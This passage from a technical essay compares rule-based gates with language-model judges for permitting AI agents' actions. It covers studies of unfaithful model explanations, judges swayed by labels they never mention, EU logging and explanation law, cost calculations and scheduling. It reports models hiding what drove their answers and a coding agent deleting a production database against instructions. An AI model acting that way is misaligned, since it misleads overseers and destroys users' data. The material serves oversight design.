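  is mara an operator or admin?  no   (role: user)
  does mara coordinate the
    job's account?               no

model judge
  verdict:     deny
  rationale:   "The user asked to cancel her own job, but this
               one appears to belong to a colleague."
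```

The four tests caused the engine's verdict, because the engine computed it from them alone. They also show what would change the verdict. If an administrator made Mara an operator, the same request would pass.

The rationale is easier to read and may well be true, but it doesn't rule out that the judge blocked the call for another reason, such as that Mara never mentioned that job number. It also doesn't show whether the judge would have allowed the call if Mara had owned the job.

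Whether the reason comes before or after the verdict also matters, because a language model writes one token after another. A reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it and is at best an accurate report of what did. Reasoning written before the verdict can influence it, but doesn't always. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment on models' internal activity, which found that models could settle on an answer early and then go on producing reasoning.

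### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers can't read a model's real reasons directly, so they change one thing in its input and check whether its explanation mentions the change. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced, and a second model judged whether the first model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

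Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7 percent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models, with no clear relationship to their size. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
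| The question's hidden data lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that models acknowledged least often are similar to things a judge at a gate commonly reads, such as an earlier approval or a remark that somebody senior wants the action. If judges behave similarly, their logs would be least reliable on questions of consent and authority.

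Some of the unacknowledged switches may be ordinary variation between runs, in which case the model had nothing to acknowledge. This could matter for the first hint, which changed only 650 of 5,976 answers. The rates also depend on the scoring method. A different procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent for the same runs.

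Chen and colleagues had run a similar test in 2025 and found much lower rates of acknowledgment, 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent. Young attributes the difference partly to the newer test's more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgment, so the higher rate is weak evidence that models have become more faithful.

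Many reasoning models write a long working text, which the user may not see, and then a short answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the working texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A long text is more likely to contain a keyword by accident, for example when the model restates the question, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. An operator who logs only the short answer is probably discarding the more informative text.

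### Judges that don't mention the label

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, all since superseded, as judges. Each model chose the better of two responses and gave a short reason. The researchers labeled one response as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels and asked again without changing the responses.

Swapping the date labels on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first response by 30 percentage points, and its stated reasons never mentioned the dates. Preferring a recent answer to a factual question is defensible, but an honest explanation would mention the date. On creative writing, where age should matter less, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either.

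Two models mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on the factual questions, but their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points. A reader of those explanations could at least have noticed the problem.

A different procedure can reduce the effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries of documents in three steps. The judge first wrote notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and the software locked these notes. The judge then scored the summaries using only the notes, and ranked them by score. Misleading labels affected the rankings and explanations much less than when the judge chose first and explained afterward. A gate could similarly have a model quote the words that might authorize an action before it decides whether they're enough.

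These experiments plant a distraction to see whether the model reports it, so they don't show how often explanations are wrong on ordinary requests. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question, such as whether a patient's data indicate heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts, with and without reading the explanation, how the first would answer a related case. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. They also contained information about the model's behavior that an outside observer couldn't have supplied.

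The two sets of results are compatible, because a model's explanations can be informative on average even if a particular one omits the fact that decided the case.

### What to keep in a judge's log

An investigator can test a judge's rationale by changing the input. If the judge wrote that it blocked the cancellation because Deniz owned the job, the investigator can change the owner to Mara in the saved input and rerun the judge several times, since its verdicts may vary. If it still blocks the call, something other than Deniz's ownership must have been enough to cause the block. This test requires the same saved inputs as a replay, so a log with only the verdict and the rationale is not enough. The judge's full working text is also worth saving if the provider makes it available.

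The rationale can also influence the reviewer. In the ETH Zurich study of phone permissions, people who had just read GPT-4o's reasons often came to prefer its choice to their own. A reviewer might therefore do better to read the request and the verdict before the rationale.

Barbieri and colleagues considered a model judge for a related task and decided against it. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, check plans that language models draft for responding to security incidents. A second model, they argue, would have complicated the audit, because somebody would then have to audit its verdicts too. Their rule-based checker instead writes a short record for each violation. If a plan consists only of restoring a compromised machine, the checker produces two:

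```
rule R2   order_violation      inserted: collect_forensics
rule R3   approval_required    removed:  restore_host
```

Anyone with the rules can confirm both entries. In designs like MetaPermit, the log reliably shows which of the model's answers led to a denial, but why the model gave that answer is as uncertain as any other rationale.

### A model trained to give reasons

Supporters of model explanations can point to LLMAC, a Mistral 7B model that Zisad trained to return a decision with an explanation. It decides access requests in a class management system with seven policies. For example, only the author may submit homework, and nobody may grade it until it has at least two reviews. It learned from about 1,000 synthetic examples and made the right decision 98.5 percent of the time. Zisad's versions of attribute-based, owner-based and role-based access control scored 58.5, 27.5 and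 14.5 percent. The model's explanations are short and plain, such as "Anyone can upload a homework."

The comparison is less favorable to the model than it looks. The correct answers came from a program that applied the seven policies. That program is itself a set of fixed rules and would score 100 percent, so rules can express these policies. The attribute-based version got every grading decision wrong, but a rule that checks whether the review count is at least two would have got them right. The experiment does show that a small model can learn a policy from examples, which is useful if nobody has written the policy down.

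Zisad doesn't report testing whether the explanations are true, and the printed examples give some reason for doubt. In one, the model refuses to let a user submit homework and explains, "Homework already submitted or user not the author." The user can't tell which of the two applies, or what to do about it. In another, the model refuses to let a user grade homework, saying the homework needs at least two reviews, although its name indicates that it has been reviewed twice. The request as printed contains only a user, an action and that name. If the name is accurate, the explanation is false.

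The output format also puts the decision before the explanation, so the explanation can't have affected the decision. The training examples paired each decision with a reason taken from the policy, which probably makes the two agree more often than they would without this training. But a model can learn which reason usually accompanies a refusal without checking which condition failed.

### Rules that people misread

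A rule's explanation is faithful, but that doesn't help much if nobody can understand the rule. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, give the example of a musician who wants to publish some songs and lyrics from online storage. In simplified form, the policy is:

```
allow  everyone to read  everything
deny   everyone to read  everything except  mp3s/A1/*.mp3

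lyrics/A1/*.txt
```

Together the two rules allow access only to the two kinds of file listed as exceptions. The explanation "the deny rule matched" would be true for every refused file, but the reader has to work through a double negative to see why. Real policies can have dozens of such statements. Misconfigured storage has exposed customer data at companies including Dow Jones and Verizon, and in such cases the software did what its settings specified.

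Vatsa and colleagues also measured how well people read policies. They showed 41 software engineers and graduate students two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 18 recognized that the second policy granted no new access, and 16 that it removed none.

A language model can explain such a policy in readable prose, but the explanation may be wrong. In the same study, reasoning models from 2025 explained cloud policies fluently but were right only 59 to 68 percent of the time when asked whether a policy would allow particular requests. Half of the requests were allowed, so guessing would have scored 50 percent.

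Their tool, PolicySummarizer, has a model write the summary and then checks it mathematically. It first converts the policy into an exact description of every file it allows. This description is correct but unreadable, and for the musician's policy it runs to more than 4,000 characters. A model then shortens it, in this case to a single line with the two file patterns. Finally, the tool compares the short version with the exact one:

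```
similarity  =  files that both descriptions allow
               / files that at least one of them allows
```

If the similarity is below a threshold the administrator has chosen, the tool discards the model's version and shows the exact one. With a threshold of 0.9, the tool would accept a summary that covers only 90 of the 100 files a policy allows, and the administrator would not learn about the other ten. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a similarity of exactly 1 for important reviews.

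The model's summary matched the real policy exactly for 497 of 546 Amazon policies and had essentially no overlap with it for 27. These figures use the best of five attempts for each policy. Without the check, an administrator could not have told those 27 summaries from the good ones.

With the tool, 39 and 38 of the 41 participants correctly answered the two questions about changed access. They had already tried the same questions without it, and Vatsa and colleagues estimate that this practice alone could have raised the number of correct answers from 16 to 28 or 29. The summaries therefore probably account for only part of the improvement. The summaries also cover only which files a policy allows, not who may read them or when, and the comparison ignores file names longer than a fixed length.

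### What would have changed the decision

Telling a refused user what would have changed the result is often more useful than giving a reason. If a model made the decision, the obvious approach is to ask it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested this on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient is at high risk of a disease. The model's answer might be that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. The researchers then gave the model the altered case and checked whether its prediction changed.

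The best models nearly always gave a change that reversed the prediction when asked for any such change, but they altered far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they generally proposed one that was too small, so a user who followed that advice would be refused again.

VeriWeave Govern, a rule-based gate, computes these statements instead. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a system that can allow an action, deny it or send it to a person for review. Its rules can require evidence, such as an approved change ticket. For each decision, the software can alter the request and run the same decision procedure again. One of the examples starts from an action that VeriWeave allowed:

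| Change to the request | Decision |
|---|---|
| None | allow |
| Remove the supporting evidence | review |
| Send secret data to an outside destination | deny |

These statements are true by construction, as long as the policy and the other facts stay the same. They can also be used to test a new version of a policy, since any statement that no longer holds means a decision has changed. The paper doesn't test whether the statements help users or reviewers.

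VeriWeave is less transparent in how it scores evidence. A small statistical model scores each piece for qualities such as authority and freshness, and the gate rejects evidence below a cutoff. An operator can recompute the score, but a person whose document scored just under the cutoff may find the rejection hard to understand or contest.

A gate can also give an accurate reason for an unhelpful decision. On 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, two human reviewers agreed with each other every time. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, matched them on 146 cases, while VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar each matched them on 120. In all 30 of their errors, the rule-based gates sent an action to a person when the reviewers would have allowed it. No gate in this comparison allowed anything the reviewers would have stopped. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues could fix the rule-based errors by changing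 the policy, using the logged reasons to find which rules to change.

The same method works with a model judge. Software can change one fact, call the judge again and report whether the verdict changed. This requires an extra model call for every change, and unstable verdicts can make the result unreliable, but it's better evidence than the judge's own explanation.

### Logging and explanation under EU law

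The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace problems and monitor how the systems operate. The article doesn't require a written rationale. Providers and the organizations that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

Annex III lists most of the uses that count as high-risk, in areas such as employment, education, essential services and critical infrastructure. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the list covers specific uses within those areas, so an AI system is not high-risk merely because an employer or a school runs it.

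These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* postponed them without rewording Article 12. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organization bases on the output of an Annex III system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

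It is less clear when this right takes effect. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, so Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the part of the Act that doesn't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. The right may therefore have little practical effect before then.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and covers both fixed rules and models. It restricts decisions that software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review it.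 The AI Act, by contrast, is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people.

Most permission checks on agents fall outside all three provisions, because refusing a tool call rarely has a serious effect on anyone's life. What matters is the decision the gate controls:

| Decision | AI Act, Article 12 | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model judge stops Mara's agent from canceling a job | no | no | no |
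| A model judge lets a hiring agent reject an applicant, with no human review | probably | probably | probably |
| Fixed rules alone refuse a person's claim for benefits | no | no | probably |
| A model judge blocks dangerous commands to a power grid | probably | no | no |

The dates above apply to the first two columns. The last row depends on whether the judge counts as a safety component. The July amendments define safety components by purpose, so a judge meant to prevent harm to people or property would probably qualify, while one that only makes the operators' work more convenient would not. The European Commission has been preparing guidelines on borderline cases. Its consultation on the drafts closed on 23 July 2026, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the law firm Arendt.

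Where Article 22 applies, another part of the GDPR entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in the case of a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form the person can understand, and that a complex formula isn't enough. A fluent rationale that leaves out the deciding factor would not meet this standard, nor would an unreadable list of matching rules. The court added that it may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which a gate can find out by rerunning the decision with that data changed.

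## Unforeseen cases and the cost of covering them

A fixed rule is reproducible and easy to explain, but somebody has to write it before the request arrives. A common objection is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent will need to do. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, argues in *Policy Engines Don't Work for AI Authorization. Here's Why* (2026) that if developers could predict what agents would do, the agents would "just be workflows". Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) make a similar argument in a scholarly paper, saying that agents' behavior depends on the path they take and "cannot be fully governed at design time".

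That is true, but it doesn't rule out fixed rules, because a rule doesn't have to name every action. The ownership rule on Mara's cluster covers jobs that nobody has submitted yet, and deny by default covers commands that don't exist yet. Kaptein and colleagues themselves propose deterministic policies. Each policy takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed action and the state of the organization, and returns the probability of a violation. An unpredictable agent has to be checked when it acts, and either a rule or a model can do that.

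A harder problem is that a rule also applies to cases its author never considered. Yu and colleagues describe such a case from the airline benchmark, where a rule required the customer's confirmation before each change. A customer confirmed a booking, the agent's first attempt failed because of a data-format error, and the agent retried the same booking. The gate blocked the retry because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent apologized and transferred the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the block, arguing that a silent retry can differ from what the customer approved. But this retry matched what the customer had approved, and a human clerk would probably have completed it.

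### Rules and standards in law

Lawmakers face a similar choice. They can set a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, which leaves somebody to decide later what counts as unreasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that Montana tried such a standard from 1995 to 1998.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) argued that a rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers must work out its content in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because people must guess how it applies to them and a court must interpret it in each case. Lawmakers create a rule once, but the cost of using a standard recurs, so the choice depends heavily on how often the situation arises. Speeding is common enough to justify the effort of setting a numerical limit, but a type of accident that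 happens once a decade may not justify a detailed regulation.

Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question. A simple rule against force-pushing blocks some harmless pushes and misses some dangerous commands. A more detailed rule would make fewer of both errors but take more work to write. When people complain that rules are crude, the problem is therefore often that too little work went into them. Rapid change makes that work harder to justify, because the organization has to keep rewriting the rules.

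*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) applies Kaplow's tradeoff to software that checks agents. A coded check runs in microseconds, while a model judge takes seconds and uses tokens. The analogy holds in that a standard takes more time and money to apply than a rule, but a model applies a standard far more cheaply than a court does. A model also decides before the action, whereas a court usually decides afterward. An agent can therefore propose an action and get an answer before acting, while a driver has to guess what a court will consider reasonable.

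In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested how well a model applies a legal standard. They gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge had to choose between the law of Kansas, which caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and the law of Nebraska, which has no cap. Some versions of the case used a rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies, while others used a standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The human judges had 50 minutes and chose the legally correct state 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard.

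This is good evidence that a model can apply a standard cheaply and consistently, but weaker evidence of how a model handles unforeseen cases. The experiment's designers gave the standard one right answer, the state where both parties lived. The human judges applied the cap in 31 percent of their decisions, although the law required it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were trying to do justice to an injured person. One reason to write a standard is to allow such departures, and GPT-5 never departed from the law. An organization that wants its judge to notice when a policy produces an absurd result can't assume from this experiment that a model will.

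Courts also have a form of accountability that a model lacks. A judge signs a decision, a higher court can overturn it, and later courts can follow it, which gradually makes the standard more definite. A model judge's verdict has no effect on the next one unless the operator saves and reuses it. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can appeal only if the operator has assigned a person to hear appeals.

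### A break-even calculation

Suppose a team can either write a rule for one kind of request or send each such request to a model judge. All the figures here are invented:

```
rule:    $2,000 to write and maintain, almost nothing per decision

model:   $0.002 per call
       + $0.018 in extra expected error
       = $0.020 per decision

break-even:   $2,000 / $0.020  =  100,000 decisions
```

The model might make one more mistake than the rule in every 1,000 decisions, with each mistake costing $18 on average. If the team's agents make this kind of request 1,000 times a day, the rule would pay for itself in 100 days. At ten requests a day, it would take 27 years, so the team would do better to leave the decision to the model.

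Nine-tenths of the model's cost in this example comes from its mistakes, so cheaper calls make little difference. If calls were free, the break-even point would rise only to about 111,000 decisions. If the model made half as many extra mistakes, it would rise to about 182,000. If the rule's mistakes cost more per decision than the model's, by more than the price of a call, the model would be cheaper at any volume. This could easily happen with a crude rule for decisions that depend on what the user meant.

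Models can also reduce the cost of writing rules. Yu and colleagues' compiler made 40 model calls to turn the airline policy into rules. The calls cost $1.02 with a hosted frontier model and nothing in fees with a small model on their own hardware. People still had to prepare the list of conditions, and somebody should review the rules. If the preparation and review took $200 of an engineer's time, the break-even point in the example would fall to 10,000 decisions.

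The calculation changes completely if a wrong decision can cause a rare, irreversible loss. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance per decision of allowing an action that destroys $500,000 worth of data, and that the rule would always block it:

```
added expected cost:   $500,000 / 1,000,000  =  $0.50 per decision

new break-even:        $2,000 / ($0.02 + $0.50)  =  about 3,850 decisions
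```

An operator would probably not discover this from experience. Of 100 teams that each used the model for 20,000 decisions, about 98 would have spent around $400 and reasonably think they had saved $1,600. The other two would have lost half a million dollars. Testing wouldn't reveal the risk either. Measuring a one-in-a-million error rate takes millions of decisions with known right answers, and Anthropic's test of real overstepping had 52 such decisions.

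Since nobody can estimate such a probability well, it makes more sense to start from the size of the loss. If an organization couldn't absorb the worst outcome of an action, it should write a rule against the action even if agents hardly ever attempt it. The rule can be short, because it only has to cover that one outcome. Oso's *Why Your Authorization Model Won't Survive Agentic AI*, another vendor's article, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live production database despite an instruction not to change any code. The agent would have done much less damage if the database had refused all deletions from its account. But if a rule blocks only one of several commands that can delete the data, the same loss can still happen.

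### Measured running costs

Yu and colleagues measured the running costs by building a model verifier similar to an existing system and comparing it with their compiled gate on the airline tasks. The verifier read the whole conversation before each change to the database.

| | Compiled gate | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls for checking, in 250 simulations | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per simulation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
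| Tasks completed on a single attempt | 47.6% | 47.2% |

The verifier added 74 percent to the average time, or about 11 seconds per call, although some of that may have gone to whatever the agent did after a refusal. The gate took about three microseconds per decision. The difference in task success was well within what chance could produce, so on this benchmark the verifier took longer without measurably improving task success. When the verifier ran on a local model, the agent succeeded on all five attempts in 16 percent of tasks, half the gate's rate.

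Anthropic's classifier, another model judge, should take much less than eleven seconds because it usually answers with a single token. The delay also matters less when an agent is working overnight than when a customer is waiting.

AuthZed points out that speed figures for policy engines leave out the time spent collecting data and delivering it to the engine. The three-microsecond figure leaves this out too, because the gate had already stored the facts it needed from earlier tool results. If a rule needs to look up a job's owner in a remote database, the lookup will take far longer than the decision.

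### Missing facts and missing judgment

AuthZed's main criticism of policy engines is that they lack "ambient context". Its article compares them to a bouncer at a wedding with a printed guest list, who will still let in a group of friends if the host falls out with them after printing it. AuthZed has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a relationship engine, which is meant to solve the problem. It concedes that a policy engine fits well when the request contains all the data for the decision.

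OpenFGA's *Policy Engines vs. Relationship Engines* explains that a policy engine such as OPA or Cedar evaluates data the caller supplies with each request, whereas a relationship engine uses facts stored in its own database, such as "Mara is a member of this group". Both apply fixed rules, and neither needs a language model. AuthZed's argument is therefore about where to keep the facts and how to keep them current, and it doesn't support letting a language model make the decision.

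AuthZed also overstates the difference. It criticizes a sample Cedar policy that gives a user named Alice access to one photo, arguing that each additional photo would need another rule. This is a limitation of the sample, because Cedar rules can also refer to groups of users and collections of resources.

WorkOS, another company in the same market, argues in *Why deterministic policies break down for AI agents* (2026) that most cases that seem to need AI judgment are missing a fact. For example, an agent should delete a document only if the person it acts for owns it. A rule that checks only the agent's role can't decide this, so the case seems to need judgment, but software can look up who owns the document. Yang, Zhou and colleagues' test of nine models supports this argument, since nearly all the misses came from missing information.

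WorkOS acknowledges that an action can satisfy every rule and still defeat the purpose of the task, or combine permitted steps in a way nobody anticipated. Applying an exact rule can also require interpreting an inexact request. A cap on refunds is a precise number, but somebody still has to work out which refund the customer's message asked for. WorkOS would let a model flag, score or propose actions in these cases but never approve them. That is sensible for payments but seems too strict for an edit that the user can undo in a minute, where a wrong approval matters less than the time a person would spend reviewing the edit.

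### Sorting the conditions

Somebody also has to decide which conditions are lookups and which need judgment. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking the deadline only requires comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgment. If the firm leaves that decision to code, the code may approve disclosures that nobody has properly assessed. Using a model to check the deadline, on the other hand, means paying for an unnecessary call.

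Rhodes had four older models from three companies sort such conditions into those suitable for code and those that need judgment. Their answers agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but of 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, GPT-4o classified 41 as suitable for code and Llama 3.1 classified 145. On the rules of a working credit agent, all four models classified too many conditions as suitable for code. Depending on the model, they misclassified between 29 and 71 percent of the conditions that needed judgment, though these percentages are rough because there were only 24 such conditions.

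One of the agent's rules forbids it to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so a check that reads it would only confirm the agent's own claim, even though the rule looks like a simple lookup. Rhodes' method rejects any check that relies on a field the agent can write, and it sends a condition to a judge if the check fails to run. Even so, three of the 20 conditions it assigned to code needed judgment. People should probably decide for themselves which conditions go to code and which to a judge when they write the policy, since they only have to do it once for each condition.

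### When no rule matches

However many rules a team writes, some requests will match none of them. Suppose an update to the cluster's software adds a command that pauses a running job, and Mara's agent asks to pause job 4127. None of the existing rules mentions pausing. The system can respond in four ways:

| Response | Cost if the action was acceptable | Cost if it was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Lost or delayed work | None, unless waiting does damage |
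| Ask a person | An interruption and a wait | The full harm, if the person approves without reading |
| Ask a model | A call, a short wait and some false blocks | The full harm, if the model misses it |
| Allow, but keep a way to undo it | Storing copies or delaying the final effect | Cleanup, plus whatever nobody can undo |

Denying every request the rules don't cover is easy to implement, but it can stop a lot of legitimate work. Yu and colleagues' rules for AgentDojo mostly refused to act on a recipient, channel or web address that the user hadn't named. Without any attacks, task success fell by 5 points on travel tasks, which could be chance, by 22.5 on office tasks, and by 76 on workplace messaging. A typical messaging request was to summarize an article that Bob had posted and send it to the team. The user doesn't give the article's address, so the rules block it as they would an attacker's.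 This approach is therefore practical only when users name the targets, rather than leaving the agent to find them.

A person's time costs far more than a model call. If reading a request takes a minute and the reviewer earns $60 an hour, each question costs a dollar, or 50 times the model's total cost in the break-even example. Reviewing the 720 requests in every 10,000 that reached OpenAI's reviewer would cost $720 with a person and $14.40 with the model. People who get too many questions also stop reading them or write over-broad rules to avoid them, so questions are better saved for high-stakes decisions. Salesforce describes claims systems that let agents handle small reimbursements but require a person's approval above a certain amount.

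Asking a model costs less and usually takes less time, but its published error rates may not apply. The requests that no rule covers are likely to be stranger than those in a test set, so the model will probably make more mistakes on them. A model can also check requests that a rule does cover. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes pairing a fixed clause with a model that checks actions against the broader standard behind the clause, such as a ban on misleading customers about prices. If an action satisfies the clause but the model finds that it conflicts with the standard, the system escalates the action before it runs. This can catch cases that the clause's author didn't foresee, but it requires a model call even when the clause is satisfied.

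Allowing the action works well if somebody can reverse it and will notice in time that they need to. Pausing job 4127 is reversible because Mara can resume it. Deleting a file may also be reversible if the system keeps a copy for a month. Sending an email or canceling a thirty-hour job is not reversible.

A system can also allow unmatched actions by accident. NHIMG, a trade publisher, warns that some tools silently switch from enforcing a policy to only monitoring when their policy data is incomplete. The dashboard may look normal while nothing gets blocked. NHIMG doesn't give examples, but an operator can test for this by removing a required fact and checking whether the gate still blocks the action.

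A team can handle different kinds of unmatched requests differently. Mara's administrators could let agents pause their own users' jobs, since that is easy to reverse, and deny any other new command until somebody has looked at it. They could also count how often each kind of request matches no rule. If agents ask to pause jobs 300 times a week, the administrators can add "pause" to the ownership rule with a one-line change. They can decide requests that come up only twice a year by hand.

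## Scheduling by language model and by rule

When no authorization rule covers a request, the system has to fall back on a default, a person, or a model. Scheduling rules rarely have this gap, because a rule that ranks jobs by age or length can also rank jobs its author didn't anticipate. But a scheduling rule may lack useful information, since it can't use a remark in a job's description, and it optimizes only for the objective somebody built into it.

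### Three jobs on one machine

Suppose three jobs arrive together at a machine that runs one job at a time. They need 8, 1 and 2 hours, and the queue lists them in that order. *First-come-first-served* runs them as listed. *Shortest-job-first* starts with the job that has the shortest expected running time. Both are *priority dispatching rules*, which compute a number for every waiting job and start the job with the best number.

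| Order | Waits in hours | Mean wait | 8-hour job finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 2 (first-come-first-served) | 0, 8, 9 | 5.7 | hour 8 |
| 1, 2, 8 (shortest-job-first) | 0, 1, 3 | 1.3 | hour 11 |
| 1, 8, 2 | 0, 1, 9 | 3.3 | hour 9 |

Running jobs from shortest to longest minimizes their mean wait. If a longer job runs directly before a shorter one, swapping them adds less to the longer job's wait than it takes off the shorter job's, so the total wait falls. Repeating such swaps puts the jobs in order from shortest to longest. This argument applies when there is one machine, the running times are known and all the jobs are present at the start.

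Now suppose the owner of the 8-hour job has written in its description that the results are due in nine hours. Shortest-first doesn't use the description, so it finishes the job at hour 11, two hours late. If the job submission form had a deadline field, a fixed rule could use it, for example by starting the shortest job that doesn't make another job late. At hour 0, the 8-hour job can wait one hour and still meet its deadline, so the 1-hour job goes first. Running the 2-hour job next would make the 8-hour job late, so the 8-hour job goes second and finishes at hour 9, just when it is due. The mean wait is 3.3 hours.

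*Exact optimization* reaches the same order with a solver. An engineer states the constraints and the objective, and the solver searches for the best schedule that satisfies them. Three jobs have six possible orders, but ten have about 3.6 million and twenty have more than two quintillion. Solvers such as Google's OR-Tools can rule out large groups of orders at once, although hard problems may still take too long. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no schedule does better on the stated objective.

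A language model could help here because it can read the note. It could then choose the order itself, or enter "9 hours" in the deadline field and leave the choice to a rule or solver.

### What the rules guarantee

*A Comparative Formal Verification Framework for General-Purpose CPU Scheduling in Rocq* (Fatima, Minhas and Rashid, 2026) proves properties of six scheduling policies, using a program that checks every step of a proof. First-come-first-served and shortest-job-first each make the same choice whenever the state is the same, and neither leaves the processor idle while a job is ready to run. Both also run every job eventually, but the proof assumes that all the jobs are waiting at the start.

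Under shortest-first, the 8-hour job never starts if a new 1-hour job arrives every hour. This is called starvation. First-come-first-served avoids it because later arrivals can't overtake the 8-hour job. A common remedy for shortest-first is to raise a job's priority as it waits.

A scheduler can also make random choices and still have provable properties. In lottery scheduling, each job holds some tickets, and the scheduler draws one to decide which job runs. Fatima and colleagues proved that the number of possible draws that select a job equals the number of tickets it holds. An administrator can therefore set each job's share in advance by allocating tickets, but nobody can set or prove shares that way when a language model does the scheduling.

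Shortest-first also needs good estimates, which are hard to get when the jobs are themselves calls to language models. In *LLMSched*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured one such application, which sorts sequences of numbers, and found that its jobs took from 10 to nearly 300 seconds. In their small example, one job averages 15 seconds but this time takes 3, and another averages 9 but takes 5. Shortest-first goes by the averages and runs the second job first, so the mean completion time is 6.5 seconds. Running the first stage of the uncertain job shows how short it is and reduces the mean to 5 seconds. Despite its name, LLMSched makes these choices with a statistical model rather than a language model.

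Exact solvers can handle many of the constraints that make scheduling agents difficult. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2026) uses OR-Tools to decide which model should run each task in a larger job, and when. Model providers limit how many requests and tokens a customer may send per minute, so the solver counts each call against the limit for 60 seconds and never lets the total exceed it. The solver also constrains the order of dependent tasks, the number of simultaneous calls and the budget, though it may relax the budget if no schedule can meet it.

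The system can solve the remaining problem again during a run, because calls sometimes fail or take longer than expected. But solving once and keeping the plan was 24.6 seconds faster, with no detectable difference in cost. Replanning often is therefore not an advantage in itself, whether a solver or a language model does it.

### A language model as the supercomputer's scheduler

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, Jadhav, Deelman and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose each job to run on a simulated supercomputer with 256 nodes and 2,048 GB of memory. They tested o4-mini and Claude 3.7 on queues of 10 to 100 jobs. Newer models have since replaced both.

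The prompt lists the free nodes and memory, the waiting jobs and a "scratchpad" of earlier decisions. It asks the model to balance fairness, total time, use of the machines and the number of jobs completed per hour. The model writes out its reasoning and then one action: start a job, slip a smaller job in early, wait, or stop. The procedure is roughly this:

```
while jobs remain:
    reasoning, action = model(state, queue, scratchpad)
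    if the action is feasible:
        carry it out
    else:
        explain which limit it would break
    add the reasoning, action and any explanation
        to the scratchpad
```

The simulator, which is ordinary code, checks feasibility. If the model tries to start a job that needs more memory than is free, the simulator rejects the job and returns the reason, which the model can use in its next decision. A mistake in the model's arithmetic therefore requires another call but can't overload the machine.

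The results depended on the objective and the mix of jobs:

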